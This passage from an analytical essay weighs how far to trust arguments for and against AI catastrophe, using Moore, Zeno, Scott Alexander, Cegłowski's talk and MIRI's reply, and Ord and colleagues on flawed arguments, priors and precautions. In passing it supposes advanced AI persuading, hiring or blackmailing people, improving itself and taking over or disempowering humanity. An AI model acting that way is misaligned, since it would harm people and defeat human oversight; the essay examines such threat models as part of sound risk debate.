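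Two of the forecasting projects avoid part of the problem. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had to judge every premise, even those that came after one they rejected, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks debating the subject. Both groups still thought a catastrophe very unlikely, as Trammell would expect. But neither group was a random sample, and superforecasters may be unusually suspicious of long arguments about unprecedented events.

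Hearing the other side doesn't always make people more accurate, either. Dutilh Novaes (2023), a philosopher who studies argumentation, notes that people who encounter arguments against their views often become more convinced of those views, and that many debates resemble games in which each side tries to score points. If the participants in such an experiment ended up further apart, that might reflect how people react to arguments more than how good the arguments were.

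People who stop believing late are also informative. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* follows an essay in which the same writer explained giving up a belief in AI doom. Hundreds of people responded to that essay, and their criticism changed the writer's mind about one part of the argument and strengthened another. Raemon came to believe in the danger after years of doubt. People who write about changing their minds are a small and self-selected group, so a few such stories on each side prove little. It would be more useful to know how many well-informed people start or stop believing in the danger each year, and which step of the argument changed their minds.

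Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only how persuasive the case is, and a false argument can be persuasive. To allow for that, researchers could give other participants two arguments of similar length on unfamiliar subjects, one known to be sound and one with a deliberate error in the middle. If 33% of readers accepted the sound argument and 25% accepted the flawed one, as in the earlier example, a thousand readers of each would be enough to detect the difference. Acceptance would then be weak evidence, raising the odds that an argument is sound by about a third. If readers accepted both equally often, the number persuaded by the case for AI risk would not be evidence of whether it was true.

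## When to doubt an argument one cannot refute

Logic doesn't require someone to believe the case for catastrophe just because she finds every premise plausible and can't see a mistake in the reasoning. If the argument is valid, she can't consistently accept all of its premises and deny its conclusion. But she can either accept the conclusion or give up a premise, and the argument's validity doesn't determine which she should do.

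### Moore's reversal

Sceptics argue that we can't rule out an evil demon who makes us imagine the whole physical world, and that if we can't, we don't know that we have hands. The English philosopher G. E. Moore famously answered that he did know he had hands, so at least one of their premises had to be false. He was more certain that he had hands than he was of any philosophical premise, so he could reject the argument without first finding out which premise was false.

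Zeno's paradox is a similar case. Zeno argued that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise with a head start, because he must always first reach the place the tortoise has just left. Mathematicians took about two thousand years to say precisely what was wrong with the argument, but anyone who had seen a fast runner pass a slow one was right to reject his conclusion.

A reader who rejects a conclusion in this way should also become less confident in the premises, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an argument has three independent premises, each 90% likely, and its conclusion is true only if they all are, so the conclusion looks 73% likely. The reader also has separate evidence that is a hundred times as likely if the conclusion is false as if it is true. She should then give the conclusion a probability of 2.6%, and her confidence in each premise should fall from 90% to about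 64%. If she denies the conclusion but remains 90% sure of each premise, her probabilities are inconsistent. She must also keep her new doubts about a premise when it appears in an argument she likes.

The reversal also needs strong evidence that doesn't come from the argument itself. Moore had such evidence because he could see his hands, but nobody can yet observe the year 2070. A feeling that human extinction is absurd is hardly evidence. The long record of new technologies that didn't destroy humanity is evidence, but much weaker than Moore's, because the case for AI risk includes reasons why AI might differ from earlier technologies.

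People can also believe in the danger more firmly than they trust any argument for it. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* calls the arguments on both sides bad, but still holds that advanced AI would almost certainly kill or disempower everyone. Its own argument defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. On that definition, building something more intelligent than humanity means handing over control. The dispute then becomes whether advanced AI would be more intelligent in that sense, since a system could surpass people at science, planning and persuasion without being able to get its way against all of them.

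### When being convinced is weak evidence

Moore trusted his judgement about hands, but the blogger Scott Alexander learned not to trust his own about ancient history, as he explains in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in January 2013. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites ancient history, and found it obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals and found them devastating, until he read the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again.

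Alexander escaped by reading other eccentric historians. Each seemed to have practically proved a theory, but the theories contradicted each other. For example, the story of Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. If someone now gives him a good argument that the early Bronze Age was quite different from what historians think, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

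He defends this with Bayes's rule. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence for the claim, and he should keep his prior probability. The table shows this for three imaginary readers who each start by giving a claim a 10% chance of being true.

| Reader | Chance that the case convinces her if the claim is true | The same if the claim is false | Her estimate if it convinces her | Her estimate if it doesn't |
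|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Fairly good judge | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Expert | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |

The novice shouldn't become more or less confident in the claim, so her failure to be convinced isn't evidence against it. In the debate about AI, a reader might find Yudkowsky and Soares convincing, then Barnett and colleagues' attack on them, and then S.K.'s reply to the attack. She is in Alexander's position, and it would be a mistake to adopt whichever view she read last.

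Alexander could defer to historians, who agreed that Velikovsky was wrong, but a novice who asks the experts about AI will find distinguished researchers on both sides. The case also covers so many subjects that hardly anyone is an expert on all of it. A machine-learning researcher has good reason to trust her judgement of an argument about how training shapes a system's goals, but she may be no better than a novice at judging how governments would respond to a rogue system. She should therefore give more weight to her judgement of Alignment Difficulty than to her judgement of Disempowerment.

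Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and reserves his caution for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He compares himself to doctors who ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated and reviewed them, because so many turn out to be wrong. He admits that the same caution protects whatever beliefs people begin with, including belief in astrology in circles where it sounds weird to doubt it. He is glad that some people lack this caution, even though they are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false.

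### Cegłowski's case against superintelligence

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski used Alexander's essay in a talk subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". The text is on his website as *Superintelligence* (2016), and it still finds new readers: Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised it approvingly in June 2026. Cegłowski is responding to Bostrom's book, whose argument he reduces to six premises:

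- thinking minds exist;
- the brain is an ordinary physical object, so machines could in principle do what it does;
- many other kinds of mind are possible, including far more intelligent ones;
- computers can still become much smaller and faster;
- an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics;
- whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

He then argues against the conclusion in two ways, and illustrates the difference with visitors in strange robes who want help preparing for a UFO's arrival. Someone taking the "inside view" judges the visitors' arguments, and after an hour might find them unanswerable. Someone taking the "outside view" notices that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they belong to a cult.

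His inside objections are to particular steps. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers them one by one. The table gives some of these exchanges.

| Cegłowski's objection | Claim in dispute | MIRI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking couldn't talk his cat into a carrier | intelligence brings control over others | an AI system with an internet connection could hire someone to do it |
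| In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out emus | intelligence wins conflicts | the more intelligent side improves with practice, as people did against rats |
| His most brilliant room-mate did nothing but smoke and play a computer game | intelligent agents are ambitious | nobody has a commercial reason to build an AI system like that |
| Surgeons can't make themselves better surgeons by operating on their own brains | a mind could keep improving itself | software can install an improved version of itself |
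| Children need years of experience to become intelligent | an AI system could develop quickly | AlphaGo was about two years old when it played the 33-year-old champion Lee Sedol |

The examples of the cat and the emus show that intelligence doesn't guarantee control, but not that an AI system would fail to control people, who are much easier than cats to persuade, hire or blackmail. MIRI's reply about the room-mate has held up well, since companies have worked hard to build agents that finish their tasks. Its reply about surgeons shows that a program could improve itself repeatedly, but not how much each improvement would help with the next. Cegłowski was right that progress would come from feeding enormous amounts of data into fairly simple networks, but this has produced far more general systems than he seems to have expected.

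One of Cegłowski's objections supports the case for worrying. He says people can't build a secure webcam, so they have no chance of giving a self-improving machine values that stay fixed. MIRI answers that developers should aim for AI systems that have limited tasks and can tolerate mistakes. But if Cegłowski is right about engineers, the Alignment Difficulty premise is more likely to be true.

### Reasons to distrust the whole argument

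Cegłowski's outside objections would apply even if every premise looked true. Some concern how reliable the reasoning is likely to be. He calls belief in superintelligence a religion for atheists, who build their god instead of believing in one at the outset, and he counts four ways it offers them immortality. He says enthusiasts admire each other for outlandish ideas. He also calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because it is fun to think about and nobody can test it by experiment.

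His other outside objections concern what the belief does to people. He says it makes programmers feel like comic book heroes, gives rich men an excuse to seek power, and distracts the industry from harms it already causes, such as surveillance. These may all be good reasons to dislike a movement, but they are not evidence about whether its prediction is true, because a true belief could have the same effects.

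MIRI's main reply is that arguments "screen off" appearances. Someone who hasn't heard an argument should give some weight to whether its defenders look like cranks, but once she has heard it and can judge it, their looks should matter much less. This is right for the expert in the earlier table, but MIRI assumes that its reader isn't a novice. The reply fails for novices, because they can't infer anything from the argument's persuasiveness and may have only appearances to judge by. Cegłowski uses Alexander's essay to suggest that most of us, including very clever people, are novices here.

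MIRI also objects that the outside view counts against unusual ideas whether they are true or false. Someone relying on it would have bet against the Wright brothers. If the agricultural scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, the outside view would have led people to reject his claim, because almost nobody in history could have made it truthfully. This is a real drawback, but a method that is wrong about Borlaug can still be right about the thousand other people who promise to save a billion lives. MIRI's stronger point is that missing a rare exception matters little when experiments take few resources and a great deal when they take many. This justifies examining a possible exception more closely, but it doesn't make the exception more probable.

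In the comments under *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, its writer complains that the talk mostly compares AI risk with other things and points out that those things aren't worrying. The complaint is fair to the comparison with religion, but not to the eleven inside objections. MIRI concedes more to Cegłowski, calling the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI a huge problem. Its reply ends with a list of five beliefs, and its author would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if any one of them turned out to be false. One is that AI systems could improve themselves with "doubling times closer to weeks than to years", a claim that observation could refute.

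Cegłowski ends by comparing our understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. Alchemists were careful experimenters with poor instruments, and they could not have known what they were missing. The comparison supports optimism less than he suggests. As he says himself, changing one element into another turned out to be possible, and people used that knowledge to make a metal that can destroy a city. An alchemist who didn't understand matter had no good reason either to predict such a weapon or to rule it out.

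### The chance that an argument is flawed

The talk begins with physicists who wondered in 1945 whether testing an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and Cegłowski says they could be confident because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. But in 1954 an American bomb test, Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had left out the contribution of one kind of lithium.

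Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this example to show that a calculated risk is conditional on the argument behind the calculation being sound. By the law of total probability, the overall risk also includes the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, she thinks the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. Her overall estimate of the risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

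Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation, of modelling and of theory. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he used the Earth's heat to estimate the planet's age at 20 to 40 million years. He had left out heat from radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about, so his contemporaries could not have pointed to this flaw however carefully they checked his premises. Serious errors aren't rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The safety argument for an American particle collider had a gap that two researchers noticed only after the collider had run for five years.

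Allowing for a flaw in the argument matters most when the calculated probability is extreme. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing such experiments. If his argument had even a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, that chance would be at least 10³¹ times the risk he calculated.

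Ord and colleagues focus on arguments for safety, but they note that the same reasoning lowers very high estimates. The next table applies it to two hypothetical arguments about AI. The risk of catastrophe is 0.1% if the first is sound and 99% if the second is. A reader who found either argument flawed would return to her prior of 10%.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk after the argument for safety | Risk after the argument for doom |
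|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 30% | 3.1% | 72% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 55% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 19% |

Both columns approach 10% as the argument becomes less reliable, so a reader can ask anyone with an extreme estimate how sure they are of their reasoning. With a prior of 10%, someone who says 99% can allow at most a 1.1% chance that their argument is flawed, even if doom is certain when it is sound, and someone who says 0.1% can allow at most a 1% chance. These are demanding standards for arguments about a technology that doesn't exist yet, especially when the best-known ones depend on disputed words such as "goal-directed". Thorstad's estimate for Carlsmith's argument was 0.00002%. If finding a flaw in his reasoning would have returned him to 1%, he could allow at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that it had one.

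Carlsmith's own estimate of 5.1% hardly changes. With a 30% chance of a flaw in the argument, it becomes 6.6% if the prior is 10% and 3.9% if the prior is 1%. Nobody should make this allowance for error twice. If a forecaster has already moved her figure towards the middle because she might be wrong, a reader who moves it again will get an answer that is too moderate.

The allowance for error can be smaller when independent arguments support the same conclusion. A 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, a larger machine near Geneva, first argued that any tiny black holes it produced would evaporate. It then argued that if they could survive and grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The second argument would hold even if the theory of evaporation were flawed. An optimist about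 AI would be in a similar position if she had one good argument that alignment is easy and another, resting on different assumptions, that a misaligned system would fail to take over.

Ord and colleagues argue that a possible flaw in *Probing the Improbable* itself makes little difference. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the 10% chance that they are right raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

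### Where the prior comes from

A reader who falls back on her prior because an argument is flawed needs to justify that prior too. The usual approach is to find a class of similar cases and see how often they ended badly, but people disagree about which cases are similar. Cegłowski puts the fear of AI in the same class as cults and religions, whose predictions of the end of the world have all failed. MIRI mentions Robin Hanson's list of earlier events that transformed the world, including the evolution of humans and the inventions of agriculture and industry. A prior based on the record of new technologies will probably be very low, much lower than one based on what humans did to less intelligent species.

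The record of failed doomsday predictions can't show that predictions of human extinction are never correct, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. The collider's safety argument had the same gap. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters don't happen, but even if they were common, every observer would live on a planet that had survived. The record is still informative, because most of these prophecies also failed to predict any lesser disaster.

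The less a reader trusts an argument, the more their prior matters. If the argument for doom in the table has a 50% chance of being flawed, a reader with a prior of 0.1% ends up at 50% and a reader with a prior of 20% ends up at 60%. If it has a 90% chance of being flawed, they end up at 10% and 28%. Alexander's novice, who gives no weight to her own reaction, keeps her prior. People who distrust all the arguments about AI therefore have the most reason to examine their priors, though they may be especially reluctant to do so.

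The prior also has to exclude the argument being judged. A reader who takes her prior from a survey or a prediction market, as Zoellner did, is using the opinions of people who have already heard the case for catastrophe. If she then adjusts that figure because the case impresses her, she counts the argument twice.

### Acting on a risk one doesn't believe in

A person can decline to believe that AI will cause a catastrophe and still think that governments should guard against one. Hospitals admit many patients with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one who is having a heart attack would be much worse. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and acquit people who are probably guilty. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) uses these examples to argue that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we take it seriously.

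Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that the cold might damage its seals, and a NASA official had replied that he was appalled by their recommendation to delay the launch. NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of one in 100,000, but its engineers thought it was about one in 100. A risk of one in 100 would not have justified believing that the next flight would explode, but it was more than enough to justify a delay.

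Price infers that people who want to set aside the danger from AI have a heavier burden of proof than those who want to take it seriously. This is a reasonable rule for making decisions, as the burden of proof is in court, but an acquittal doesn't show that the defendant is innocent. Likewise, the rule isn't evidence that a catastrophe is more likely, and proponents can't use it to defend a weak premise.

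How low the bar should be also depends on the measure. On a simple calculation of expected losses, a precaution is worth taking if

probability of the catastrophe × share of that risk the precaution removes × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

Suppose a precaution would halve the risk. If it costs a thousandth of what the catastrophe would destroy, it is worth taking when the risk is above 0.2%, but if it costs a tenth, the risk has to be above 20%. Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the risk at 2.6%, should therefore support the cheap precaution but not the expensive one, while someone who puts it at 50% should support both. They can agree on the cheap precaution without settling which premises are true, but they would have to confront their disagreement over probabilities to decide on the expensive one.

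The former believer who writes Deep Dish takes a position like this. He doesn't think language models will lead to AGI, and he expects a true AGI to be open to good arguments. But he has no proof that it would be safe, so he hopes people will build very capable AI tools but fail, at least for now, to create a successor species.

Cegłowski's complaints about how the belief affects people matter here because they are claims about the downsides of precautions. If worrying about superintelligence makes the industry neglect surveillance or helps a few companies gain power, those harms count against taking precautions. MIRI expects attention to one danger from AI to draw attention to the others, and says that little is lost by starting early if the problem turns out to be easy. Neither side offers much evidence about which effect is larger.

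The best-known objection to acting on small probabilities is "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so enormous that handing the wallet over seems worthwhile even if he is almost certainly lying. Reasoning this way would let anyone get anything from you by inventing a bigger threat. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply works against a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%, but not against one who puts it at one in ten million and thinks everyone else's figures come from bad arguments.

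Ord and colleagues give a more general answer. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel out. With AI they don't obviously cancel, because people have described in some detail how a powerful misaligned system could do harm. But a precaution against AI has to pass the same test, since it could also make a catastrophe more likely. For example, if only the most careful developers agreed to stop, one of the others might build the first very powerful system.
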